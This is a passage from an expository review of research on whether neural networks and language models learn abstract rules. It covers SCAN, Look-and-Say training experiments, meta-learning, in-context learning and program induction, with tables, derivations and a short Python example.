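Then the researchers held back all the commands whose answers were longer than 22 actions. The best network got 20.8% of these right. Accuracy rose to 60.2% when the researchers gave that network the correct length of each answer, so part of the trouble was stopping at the right point. Even with this help, accuracy fell from 96% for answers of 24 actions to 23% for those of 48.

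In the hardest test, the training data included "jump" only as a one-word command, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out "jump twice". The best of 180 network designs got 1.2% of the commands containing "jump" right. When "turn left" was the command shown only on its own, the best design got 90.3% right. The researchers think the results differ because the action of turning left appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", while the jumping action appeared only in the answer to "jump" itself. This resembles Marcus's tenth output unit, which had also been trained to do only one thing.

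Lake and Baroni conclude that the networks lack rules such as "the translation of *x twice* is the translation of *x*, two times", in which x can be any command. But in their own follow-up, the network got 38% of the other combinations right with 8 combined "jump" commands added to the training data, and 88% with 32. So it did learn to combine "jump", but gradually and from dozens of examples, whereas a rule would have worked at once.

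The mistakes were also odd. In one typical run of the "turn left" test, the network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Nobody who understood the parts would make that mistake, and it would not show up in an accuracy figure of 90%.

Lake and Baroni did not test people, so their comparison with human learners rests on intuition. In Lake, Linzen and Baroni's later study of an invented language, adults did far better than 1.2% but not perfectly. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argue that SCAN does not always capture the generalisation it was meant to test. They propose adding the reverse task, recovering the command from the actions, and show that models good at one direction are not necessarily good at the other.

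Other follow-ups mostly supported the original result. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tests new combinations of words that the network has already seen in many combinations, so the objection that "jump" was too unfamiliar does not apply. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks again failed to learn compositionally. A later study found that convolutional networks, which process a whole sentence in overlapping windows, did better but made unsystematic errors. Lake and Baroni suggested training a network on many environments governed by similar rules, and others developed this idea into a different view of what networks can learn.

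### Look-and-Say from two million examples

Zadrozny ran the only published test of this view that uses the Look-and-Say rule itself. The sequence grows too fast to supply much training data, so Zadrozny trained networks to take arbitrary strings of 1s, 2s and 3s and produce the string that describes each one. To make the data, Zadrozny took all 14,348,907 fifteen-character strings of these digits, shortened every run of four or more to three, and drew 2 million examples from the result.

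The first network was an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer, with 35,653 weights. By the end of training, its per-digit error on new strings was stable at about 1.5%. Zadrozny then gave it the first six terms of the actual sequence, and it got all six wrong. For 1, it wrote 12311312131113222321 instead of 11.

The later networks had *attention*, a mechanism that lets a network look back at any part of the input as it writes each digit. Zadrozny calls them transformers, the design used in today's language models, but the tutorial code they were based on adds attention to a recurrent network. These networks made between 33 and 158 errors on 10,000 test strings and still missed about half of the first eleven terms.

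The lengths of the training strings help explain the failures. About three-quarters of the strings in Zadrozny's file have fifteen digits, and a shorter one arises only when a long run has been cut. Strings of one or two digits can't occur. The table's estimates of how many of the 2 million strings had each length follow from this description of the file.

| Input term | Training strings of that length | LSTM | Attention model A | Attention model B |
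|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | wrong | right | wrong |
| 11 | none | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 21 | none | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1211 | about 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 111221 | about 30 | wrong | right | right |
| 312211 | about 30 | wrong | right | right |
| 13112221 | a few hundred | | right | right |
| 1113213211 | a few thousand | | wrong | right |
| the 14-digit term | over 300,000 | | wrong | wrong |
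| the 20-digit term | none | | wrong | wrong |
| the 26-digit term | none | | wrong | wrong |

Together, the two attention models made eleven errors on these terms, eight of them at lengths that never occurred in training. The LSTM's answers to the first six terms were all 18 to 24 digits long, although the correct answers had two to eight. Answers in the training data are typically about twenty digits long, so the LSTM seems to have produced answers of roughly that length regardless of the input.

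The test sample could not have shown any of this, because it came from the same file as the training data, and most samples of 10,000 strings from that file would not contain any of six digits or fewer. The accuracy above 98% therefore applies to strings of around fifteen digits and does not show what the network does with the input 1. This is the sound part of Zadrozny's conclusion, and it applies to any network whose test data resemble its training data.

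Zadrozny goes further and writes that the programs "arguably had no clue how to solve the puzzle", which may be fair for the LSTM but is too strong for the attention models. Both attention models got the terms 1211 and 312211 right, and neither term can have been among the training examples. Any string in the file shorter than fifteen digits must contain a run of three, because strings could only become shorter by having a long run cut, and these two terms contain no such run.

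Every wrong answer that model B gave is either the right answer with extra digits after it or the right answer cut off early. For 21 it wrote 1211 and then 2332, and for the 20-digit term it wrote the first 18 of 26 digits correctly and stopped. Model B had apparently learned part of the rule, how to read out runs, but not when to stop, much like the SCAN networks that improved when researchers told them the length.

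Length does not explain every error. Both models got the 14-digit term wrong, although about one training string in six had 14 digits. Two networks with such low error rates would rarely both fail on the same ordinary string by chance, and the failure has no obvious cause.

Zadrozny also tried the reversed task, in which the network receives 312211 and has to return 111221. This looks easier because the digits come in pairs, and the first digit of each pair gives the number of copies of the second. A network with attention made only 10 to 20 errors on 20,000 test strings but missed four of ten terms from the sequence. The right answers to those four had one, two, two and twenty digits, while the training answers all had three to fifteen digits. The network got the other six terms right, and their answers all had lengths within the training range.

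Zadrozny also argues that if a network had ever found the rule during training, it would have made no errors from then on. This assumes that a learner either has a rule completely or lacks it, but the SCAN networks improved gradually. A few errors in 10,000 could come from a network that follows the rule imperfectly.

The experiment also provides little evidence about learning from a few examples, because the networks saw 2 million and started from random weights, without an adult's experience of counting, reading and puzzles. A fairer version would train on every length from one to fifteen and test on longer strings, which would show whether the networks struggled with the rule or only with lengths they had never seen.

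### What universal approximation proves

Zadrozny offers a mathematical explanation for the failures. Universal approximation theorems state that a large enough neural network can approximate any *continuous* function (roughly, one whose value never jumps) as closely as desired on a bounded range of inputs. Look-and-Say is defined only on separate strings of digits, so many continuous functions pass through all its values, and none is the natural choice. Zadrozny suggests that networks may learn the rule poorly because there is no single function to approximate.

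The theorems do cover the task in the experiment. There are finitely many strings of up to fifteen digits, and a continuous function can take any values on a finite set of points, so some network answers every string correctly. Zadrozny concedes that universality should apply. But this does not help defenders of networks, because, as Marcus wrote in 1998, "these proofs only pertain to what networks can represent, not what they can learn". They guarantee that suitable weights exist for some network, but not that training will find them in a given network.

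The lack of a natural continuous function probably does not explain the failures either. The network's answers depend on the function's values at the strings themselves, not between them. On strings it has not seen, the network, like any learner, depends on its prior, which comes from its design and from the way training changes its weights. Marcus's experiment explains the failures much better than the theorems do, because it shows step by step why one kind of network ends up with a rule that people would not choose.

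Zadrozny also cites two results that seem to conflict, and is unsure how to reconcile them. Hahn proved that networks built on attention cannot handle certain repeating patterns unless the networks grow with the length of the input. Yun and colleagues proved that such networks can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. The results are compatible because Hahn's concerns a network of fixed size given longer and longer inputs, while the approximation result concerns a bounded set of inputs and allows the network to be as large as necessary. Hahn's case is the relevant one for Look-and-Say, because a learner with the rule can apply it to a string of any length, given enough time and paper.

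### The view since language models

Researchers next applied similar tests to language models. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, by Gendron, Bao and colleagues, tested models up to OpenAI's GPT-4 on a range of small rule-finding tasks. In one, the models saw four examples and then had to swap a list's first two items with the next two. All the models did poorly across the datasets, and the researchers concluded that language models fail to grasp abstract patterns. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the finding now describes an early stage, as does a 2021 remark by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Zadrozny, that "no current AI system is anywhere close" to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies.

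Marcus remains the best-known defender of the view, but he has changed what he says about the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, reported that it scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, and 99% with different software around it. In this test, the solver has to work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games. ARC Prize also found that the model kept compact symbolic notes on each game, including the current level, the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system impressive and the notes "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world.

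This is partly right. In 1998 Marcus wrote that networks might escape their limits if their design implemented the manipulation of symbols, and a model that writes down symbols and works with them is at least close to that. But he also argued that networks trained in the usual way do not learn rules that extend to new cases. If Astra learned its note-taking through training, that claim is wrong for networks of this size and amount of training, whatever one calls the result. If OpenAI built the ability in, the claim may still be true. Marcus points out that little is known about how the system works, so outsiders cannot yet tell which happened.

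He now sees the main open question as whether the ability holds up outside tests like ARC-AGI. He expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks and better results where a computer can check the answer. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that current AI could not have produced it without months of guidance from an expert.

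These claims are weaker than the ones Marcus made in 1998. He gave a definite prediction for the copying experiment and a reason for it, and anyone could run the experiment. "Not robust" describes almost any system that sometimes fails, including people, unless the claim specifies which cases should fail. Marcus's older work suggests a way to specify them, by naming a feature that never varied in the training examples, such as the last digit or the length of the string, and testing what happens when it changes.

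## The view that networks learn to infer rules from varied training

Zadrozny's networks were trained on a single rule with two million strings. Some researchers think this is the wrong kind of training for a few-shot learner. A network trained on a different rule each time gains nothing by memorising any one of them, and may instead learn a general ability to infer rules from examples. If so, the failures in the copying and SCAN experiments came from training that was too narrow, and are only weak evidence about networks in general.

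### A new rule every time

In *meta-learning*, training consists of many small tasks, called episodes. For each episode, a program picks a hidden rule at random, such as "write every digit twice". It applies the rule to a few strings to make study examples, such as 12 → 1122 and 3 → 33, and picks a new string, such as 21, as a test. The network receives the examples and the test string in one input and produces an answer. The program compares that answer with the correct answer, 2211, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error.

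The next episode might use the rule "reverse the string", so that 12 gives 21 and the right answer for 21 is 12. A network whose weights had stored "write every digit twice" would now make a mistake. Over thousands of episodes, only adjustments that help the network use the study examples, whatever rule they follow, keep reducing the error. After training, a user can give the network examples of a rule that never came up. Because the weights are now fixed, anything the network learns from these examples is learned in context.

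The ideal result of such training can be derived with a little mathematics. Let x be everything the network has seen so far in an episode, and y the item that comes next. Training programs usually score a prediction by its surprise, −log₂ q(y | x), where q(y | x) is the probability the network gave the correct item. The surprise is zero bits if that probability was one, and one bit if it was one half.

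The program draws rule h with probability P(h). Many different rules can produce the same opening x, so across all the episodes that begin with x, the next item is y with probability

P(y | x) = Σ P(h | x) · P(y | h, x)

where the sum runs over the rules and P(h | x) comes from Bayes' rule with P(h) as the prior. The network's average surprise on these episodes is

−Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x) + Σ P(y | x) log₂ [P(y | x) / q(y | x)]

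with both sums over the possible next items. Nothing in the network affects the first sum. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if q(y | x) equals P(y | x) for every y. The network with the lowest possible error therefore predicts exactly as a Bayesian learner would, weighting each rule's prediction by that rule's posterior probability, although the training program never tells it what the rules are.

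Suppose a program generated training sequences, choosing rules in proportion to the invented prior odds in the earlier example of continuing 1, 11, 21. The ideal network would make the same predictions as the solver in that example, and the prior would be how often each rule appeared in training.

The same reasoning limits how much evidence an ideal learner needs. If a rule fixes every term, the Bayesian average gives the whole sequence a probability of at least the rule's prior probability, P(h), so the sequence's total surprise can't exceed −log₂ P(h) bits. Look-and-Say has a prior probability of 6% in this example, so the total is at most about 4 bits, however long the sequence runs. If the rule were a million times rarer, the limit would be about 20 bits higher. Whether a few examples are enough thus depends on both the rule and the learner's training.

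This describes the best possible predictor, and a real network may fall well short of it. Even the ideal network does not have to contain anything that corresponds to a single rule, because training scores only its predictions.

### Learning an invented language

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried this method on the invented language of coloured circles that they and Linzen had taught to adults. They trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly drawn grammar. None of the episodes used the grammar that the 25 human participants had learned. In each grammar, four words stood for single colours and three were function words, whose rules rearranged and repeated the colours of the words around them. Each episode had 14 study examples and ten test instructions.

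| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Right when the answer was longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave each word exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with the order-swapping word that kept the words' order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The close match in the first row is less impressive than it looks because Lake and Baroni designed the training to match human accuracy. They wanted to model people's mistakes as well as their correct answers, so for a fifth of the test instructions in training they replaced the correct answer with one produced by a typical human bias. They chose that fraction to match human accuracy. In about half of those cases the bias was to give each word one circle, and the network's share of such errors is closer to half than to the human figure.

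Other results are better evidence for the view. The figures in the table come from sampling the network's answers in proportion to their probabilities. When Lake and Baroni instead took its most probable answer each time, the best training run got every instruction right, and the average over ten runs was 92.9%. A transformer of the same design trained only on the 14 study examples, without episodes, got none right in any of ten runs. The three best networks also applied 26 function rules that were not in their training with over 99% accuracy, though each rule was a new arrangement of two familiar parts.

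The method also worked on SCAN's hardest test, in which "jump" appears only on its own in the training data. The researchers randomly reassigned the meanings of the action words in most training episodes, so "jump" might mean walking in one and turning left in another. The network got 99.78% of the combined "jump" commands right, while an ordinary transformer got less than 1%. But it got none of the commands in SCAN's length test right. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works on new test items when the episode resembles the practised ones, but fails when the kind of episode is unfamiliar.

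### What the critics found

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested whether a trained network could learn rules with output lengths it had not seen in training. In the training grammars, every function word produced between two and eight circles. They then gave the network a new word meaning "repeat the colour n times" and varied n. The network learned the word for n from 2 to 8, with accuracy dropping as n grew, but could not learn it for 9, or even for 1, which only requires copying the colour once. When they trained new networks without any rules of length four, the networks did not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although their training included lengths three and five.

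This is the same problem as in Marcus's copying experiment, but with rules in place of individual examples. Marcus's network had never seen a last digit other than 0, and Lake and Baroni's had never seen a function word that produced a single circle. A meta-trained network is not tied to the particular rules in its training, but what all those rules have in common can still become a fixed assumption.

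Some failures occurred on the kinds of problems that training had covered. Goodale and Mascarenhas drew 100 random test strings in the same language that people had learned and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 right under all the assignments, 25 under none, and 24 under some. It got one string right 16% of the time when the word it had seen only on its own meant yellow, and 62% of the time when that word meant green. Colours are interchangeable in these grammars, so a learner with the rule would be equally accurate in both cases.

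Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, found a more serious problem. Their copy of the network scored 95.2% on Lake and Baroni's own validation episodes, but most of those episodes were easy. About three-quarters of the training instructions used at most one function word, and 178 of the 200 validation grammars combined types of rule that had occurred together in training. Accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word instructions to 64.5% on eight-word ones, the longest in training, and to 16.3% on nine-word ones.

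They then taught the network two function words in one episode, one that swapped the order of its neighbours' colours and one that kept it. The network reproduced all the study examples. When tested separately on the inner and outer parts of a longer instruction that alternated the two words, it got both right at least 98.8% of the time. On the whole instruction, it got 0% right in one arrangement and 2.6% in the other. In the arrangement where it got none right, about 80% of its answers matched what the instruction would have meant if every function word had swapped the order.

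Lake and Baroni's account predicts failures on unfamiliar lengths and types of rule. It does not predict this failure, because the instruction was no longer than those in training and the training covered both types of rule. Removing the human errors deliberately included in the training data did not help either. This is strong evidence that the network had not learned to apply rules in general, even within the small domain it was trained on. It is not certain that people would do much better, because nobody has tested them on these instructions and about one in five of their answers was wrong even on an easier test.

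### Learning from ordinary text

Language models learn from examples in the prompt, although the first ones to do so were not trained on episodes. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) credits GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, with the first demonstration of this at scale.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a reason why predicting the next piece of text could be enough to teach a network to infer rules. Documents are coherent over long stretches, so a model that can tell from the first lines whether a document is a French vocabulary list, a league table or a set of arithmetic exercises will predict the rest better. Each document then works like an episode, with a hidden topic or format in place of the hidden rule. A prompt with several examples presents the same problem, because the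 model has to infer what the examples share. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial body of text with this property, and both transformers and LSTMs trained on it learned from examples in the prompt.

Research on belief dynamics has since extended the Bayesian account from toy networks to full-sized language models, as in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). But the account is an approximation. In Lake and Baroni's 2023 test of GPT-4, the model got 58% of the instructions right when the examples and questions were ordered from short to long, and 14% when they were in random order. The order of the examples carries no information about the grammar, so an ideal Bayesian learner would have ignored it. GPT-4 is several generations old, and its scores don't show what current models can do.

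It is also unclear whether a language model averages over rules or settles on one. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. With few flips in the prompt, the models continued in a random-looking way, and with more they switched abruptly to the pattern. Bigelow and colleagues think this suggests that the models choose a single rule, since averaging should change the predictions gradually. The evidence is suggestive at best, because averaging can also produce a fast switch. Each flip that a fixed pattern predicts correctly doubles the pattern's odds against a fair coin, so even perfect averaging would raise its probability from 1% to 99% in about 13 flips.

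### When a network infers and when it recalls

A network trained on many rules can handle a prompt by checking which of its stored rules fits the examples, or by working the rule out from the examples alone. Only the second method helps with a rule that was not in training.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how much variety in training a network needs to learn to infer rules. Each rule was a list of eight hidden numbers. Each example had eight inputs and one output, which was the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its hidden number, plus some noise. The network saw up to 16 examples per episode. The researchers varied the number of different rules in training but kept the total amount of training the same.

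When trained on few rules, the network behaved as if no others existed. It predicted with a weighted average of the stored rules and did badly on new ones. When trained on many, its predictions matched ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any list of hidden numbers. The change came between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. More training on the same rules pushed the network towards recall below this range and towards the general method above it. Larger networks needed more rules before they switched to the general method, presumably because they can store more.

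If training uses a finite list of rules, the derivation above implies that the predictor with the lowest error assigns probability only to rules on that list. A perfectly trained network therefore could not learn a new rule. The networks of Raventós and colleagues succeeded on new rules because they fell short of the optimum for their training data.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain why a network would fall short in this useful way. They assume that training favours predictors that are simple as well as accurate. A stored list gets longer with every rule, while the general method stays the same size, so beyond some number of rules training favours the general method despite its slightly higher error. For a similar reason, the Look-and-Say program is preferable to a polynomial that needs another coefficient for every term.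 With three adjustable constants, their model closely predicted the outputs of transformers on three kinds of task throughout training, without using the weights.

The trade-off shifts as training continues, because small gains in accuracy add up over more data. At intermediate levels of variety, a network can learn the general method and later lose it to recall. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in the variety of training rules, using a task where each rule set the odds of which of ten symbols would follow the current one. Below the lower threshold, the network ended up recalling stored rules. Between the two, it learned the general method only temporarily, and above the upper one it retained the method. They attribute the lower threshold to a race between circuits and the upper one to how many rules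 the network can store.

Gibson and colleagues point out that recalling a rule also takes fewer examples than inferring one, because picking a rule from a list requires less evidence than estimating it from scratch. Success from very few examples is therefore most informative when the rule is known to be new to the network.

These experiments used small networks and one family of rules at a time. A language model trains on far more varied text, but it is also far larger, so it may well infer some rules and recall others.

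### A model that has never seen real text

The Prior-Fitted Language Model, which Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich released in October 2026, comes closest to a clean test because its designers know exactly what it trained on. It has about 300 million weights and trained on 150 billion bytes of synthetic data, with no real text. A new random program generated each training sequence. Each program has 8 to 32 connected nodes, and each node holds a number that it updates from its neighbours' numbers, with a little noise. At every step, eight of the nodes together determine one output byte. No program came up twice, so recalling stored sequences could not help.

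The model then predicted Wikipedia text in six languages with its weights fixed. After a million bytes, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language, compared with eight bits if all 256 values were equally likely. It also predicted source code, speech recordings and protein sequences better than standard compression programs did, and it learned to count, including through carries, from lists of numerals alone. These results are the clearest evidence so far that varied training produces a general ability to learn, since nothing in the training resembled a written language.

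One of the sequences Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tried is the Kolakoski sequence, a close relative of Look-and-Say. It consists of 1s and 2s and begins 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1. Its runs have lengths 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, and so on, which is the sequence itself. Someone who knows this rule can continue the sequence without error. Look-and-Say, by contrast, records each run's digit as well as its length and so produces a new term.

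The model's loss fell to 0.11 bits per symbol after 100,000 symbols and was 0.13 after a million, compared with one bit for guessing. This does not show that the model found the rule, because a predictor could match that score by knowing which short strings can occur, without using the rule that refers back to a distant part of the sequence. No run is longer than two, so after 11 or 22 the next symbol is certain. A predictor that knew only this and treated the length of each run as a coin toss would have a loss of one bit per run, or about 0.67 bits per symbol, because runs average about one and a half symbols. The run lengths form the same sequence, so they too never repeat three times, and using that fact cuts the loss by another third. After five such steps, the loss is (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13 bits per symbol.

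The total log loss supports the same conclusion. Between 100,000 and a million symbols, the model's loss was roughly 100,000 bits. An ideal Bayesian learner's loss over the entire sequence is at most −log₂ P(h), which would be a few hundred bits for any rule that a short program can express and that has a reasonable prior probability. Either rules like Kolakoski's were almost absent from the training programs, or the model is far from ideal on them. The first is likely, since the programs are small and noisy, and keeping one's place in Kolakoski takes a memory that grows with the sequence. The network's design may also contribute, because at the millionth symbol the digit that determines the current run is about 333,000 symbols back, and the model's attention reaches only 262,144.

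The experiment provides little evidence about learning from a few examples. The first six terms of Look-and-Say contain 21 digits, and people often work out the rule from them. The model reached its best results after hundreds of thousands of symbols, or after 8,192 examples when it had to choose the larger of two numerals. Its training left it with very broad expectations, so it needed a lot of evidence. Training on programs that count, copy and compare runs would probably reduce the number of examples needed by a lot, but it would also make the training more similar to the test.

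### The strongest form of the view

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that networks now show behaviour that once seemed to require rules in people, such as combining familiar parts, producing new structures and learning from little data. They conclude that this behaviour can no longer prove that human thought works by manipulating symbols, but they do not argue that networks contain rules. They still find symbolic rules useful for describing the problems that both people and networks have to solve, and they note that the networks learned from data that symbolic systems had generated, such as language and computer code.

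Proponents of this view argue that a network trained from scratch learns differently from one with broad prior training. The networks in the older SCAN and copying experiments began with random weights, so their biases came almost entirely from their design. A language model, like an adult in a psychology experiment, has biases from all its earlier experience, and these can favour short, rule-like solutions.

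Griffiths and colleagues concede that large gaps remain between language models and people. Models train on trillions of words, while a person needs an estimated 10 million to 100 million to learn a language. A change as small as a misspelling can alter a model's behaviour in ways it would not if the model were following a rule. But because people also follow rules imperfectly, the researchers want models and people judged by the same tests.

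Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that matching people's behaviour would still not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which was to explain why thought is systematic at all. A network that becomes systematic only through suitable practice could have turned out unsystematic. They are right about what the argument from systematicity requires, but their objection matters less to someone who wants to know whether a network will apply a new rule correctly, because that is a question about behaviour.

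Willkomm and colleagues propose a useful behavioural experiment, training on a wider range of episodes to see whether the failure to combine two known rules disappears or only moves to longer combinations. The studies of task variety give some reason for optimism, because their networks switched to a general method once there were too many rules to store. In all of those studies, however, a single calculation solved every task, whereas an instruction that alternates two function words requires the network to find two rules and apply them in the right order.

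## The view that rules come from searching over explicit hypotheses

Willkomm and colleagues' network could not alternate two rules it had learned separately. A computer program does this easily, because one piece of code can pass its result to another. Some researchers therefore think a learner should represent a rule as a program. They see learning as a search for a short program that reproduces the examples, with a neural network proposing programs worth trying.

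Researchers call this *program induction*. *Harmonizing Program Induction with Rate-Distortion Theory* (2024) traces the idea to Solomonoff and Gold, who in the 1960s described learning as inferring which program generated the data. Cognitive scientists, including Fodor, later used programs to model human thought.

### Searching for the Look-and-Say rule

The first five terms of the sequence supply four examples: 1 becomes 11, 11 becomes 21, 21 becomes 1211, and 1211 becomes 111221. Suppose a learner proposes "add ten" and runs it on each. The program gets the first two examples right but turns 21 into 31, so the learner drops it. Next it tries counting each digit's total. That gets three examples right and turns 1211 into 3112. The correct answer, 111221, begins "one 1, one 2", which suggests that the 1s on either side of the 2 need separate counts. The learner revises the program so that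 it restarts the count whenever the digit changes:

```
def next_term(s):
    out, count = "", 1
    for i in range(len(s)):
        if i + 1 < len(s) and s[i + 1] == s[i]:
            count += 1
        else:
            out += str(count) + s[i]
            count = 1
    return out
```

The program carries out the left-to-right count described earlier. It reproduces all four examples, turns 111221 into 312211, and turns Zadrozny's test string 446988 into 24161928, even though none of the examples contained the digits 4, 6, 8 or 9.

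Writing the rule as a program also settles questions that the English version leaves open. Given ten 5s, this program writes 105 and on the next pass reads the 1 and the 0 as separate digits, which Conway's version does not do.

The version that counts in base three also passes all four checks. A learner that prefers short programs would still choose correctly here, but only because Python's designers count in tens and made base ten the default, so base three would take extra code.

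The hard part is finding the program. A language with 20 building blocks allows 3.2 million strings of five blocks and about 10 trillion strings of ten. Most of these would not run, but the number that do also grows exponentially with length, so trying them in order soon becomes impractical. A network that proposes likely programs improves the chance of finding the right one. If each proposal has probability p of being right, then N independent proposals include the right program at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A network that is right once in a thousand tries would find the rule 86% of the time with 2,000 proposals.

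*Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* describes an early system of this kind. Its developers trained a network on many invented rule systems, much as Lake and Baroni later did, but had it write candidate rules instead of answering directly. The system then searched these candidates for rules that fit the examples, and it could outperform networks that had meta-learned to answer directly.

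Muggleton (2023), in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, combines a preference for short programs with a preference for specific ones. The preference for specific programs is related to the size principle in the number game. In early results, a system called DeepLog used the two preferences together to build fairly complex programs from a single example.

### How people learn list rules

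Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, tested whether people learn as if they were searching for programs. They wrote 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another. For each rule, participants had up to eleven rounds in which they saw an input list, typed a guess at the output and then saw the correct one.

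One rule repeats each number, so 9, 2 becomes 9, 9, 2, 2. Nearly all participants found it within three examples. A harder rule gives the third, second and first numbers, then always a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. About half never found it, and the rest usually needed three to five examples.

The researchers counted a rule as learned once a participant made no further mistakes. For 54 of the 100 rules, at least half the participants learned the rule within eight rounds. Accuracy averaged 52% and ranged from 4% on the hardest rule to 87% on the easiest. Programming experience made little difference, with participants who reported none averaging 49% and those with substantial experience averaging 53%, so people were probably not just reusing what they knew about code.

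MPL, the model that best fitted these results, has no neural network. Most program searches change a candidate a little at a time and keep the changes that help. MPL can also apply larger operations that reorganise a whole program. For the doubling rule, it begins with a program that only stores the examples. One operation splits each example into its first number and the rest. The answer for 1, 3, 9, 7 becomes "1, 1, then the answer for 3, 9, 7", and the answer for 3, 9, 7 becomes "3, 3, then the answer for 9, 7". Another operation lines up these statements, keeps what they share and puts a variable wherever they differ. The result is "x, x, then the answer for the rest", which holds for any x. Marcus's copying network did not learn this kind of rule over variables.

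MPL penalises both the length of a rule and the length of the route to it, and removing either penalty made it fit human data much worse. The route to the hard rule is very short, just storing the examples and lining them up, but the rule's program is long, so a learner needs several examples before the rule is worth accepting.

Rule and colleagues compared MPL with other search programs and two neural networks. With 500,000 search steps per round, MPL and a program called Fleet, which lacks the larger operations, both performed about as well as people. Two programs that searched exhaustively and an older network that drew independent guesses did no better than the 25th percentile of participants. OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, roughly reached that percentile. When the researchers cut the number of steps to 5,000, Fleet did much worse, while MPL still learned at least 84% as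 many rules as before.

The smaller budget matters because people answer quickly. Their median response took 14.7 seconds, and three-quarters of responses took less than 30. Thirty seconds is enough time for 3,000 to 6,000 mental steps if each takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, but for perhaps 30 to 60 if each takes half a second or more. MPL stayed within the human range even with 20 steps per round.

So a search can be fast enough to be a realistic account of human learning. Whether people do search in this way is less certain, partly because the researchers chose rules that mostly suited MPL's operations. MPL got no answers right on 12 of the rules, and it had no suitable operation for 11 of those. They included some that people found fairly easy, such as adding up a list or reversing it. People must therefore have more operations than MPL, or some way of making new ones.

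*Overcoming the Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoff in Program Induction* (2024) suggests that people may either search an enormous language of rules, guided by strong proposals drawn from the examples, or learn from experience a smaller language suited to each kind of task. A neural network could plausibly supply the proposals.

### Writing the rule or going straight to the answer

A network can also predict the answer directly, without writing a program, which is called transduction. Earlier researchers disagreed about which approach was better. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared them by training two networks that differed only in whether they had to produce a program or the answer.

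Both networks started as the same open language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and trained on the same invented grid puzzles. To make the puzzles, the researchers wrote Python solutions to 100 puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI, and code to generate new input grids. Language models then mixed and altered these programs to produce 100,000 new puzzles. The induction network learned to write a puzzle's program from its examples, and the transduction network learned to write the answer grid.

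At test time, the induction network generated up to 2,048 programs per puzzle, and the researchers discarded every program that failed to reproduce the examples. The transduction network always produces an answer but has no such check. The combined system therefore used a program if any passed, and otherwise used the transduction network's answer. The table gives the share of 400 puzzles solved within two tries when the descriptions of the training puzzles came from a weaker or a stronger model.

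| Model that described the training puzzles | Induction | Transduction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
| GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |

The combined system can only solve a puzzle that at least one of its networks solves. In the second row, the separate scores add up to 34.03%, so at most about 7.5% of the puzzles can have been solved by both networks. The transduction network therefore missed at least 60% of the puzzles that the induction network solved.

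Networks trained from different random starting points always differ somewhat, so Li and colleagues trained many induction networks and many transduction networks. Two networks tended to solve the same puzzles only if they were of the same kind. Induction was better at exact computation and at combining several ideas, while transduction was better at puzzles that depend on looser perceptual judgments.

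The researchers trained two networks, only one of which had to write the rule down as a program. Every training puzzle came from a Python program, which ought to have favoured the network that wrote programs, yet the other did nearly as well. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that few-shot learning always needs an explicit rule. It also complicates the contrast with the meta-learning view, since both networks had meta-learned from many varied tasks.

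An explicit rule can fit the examples and still be wrong. About 9% of the programs that reproduced all of a puzzle's examples gave the wrong answer on the test grid. About half of these wrong programs came from puzzles where most of the programs that fit the examples were right, so a majority vote would have removed those errors. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), which covers more recent models, likewise gives accuracy on the test grid as much weight as the rate at which programs fit the examples.

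### From sampling to refinement

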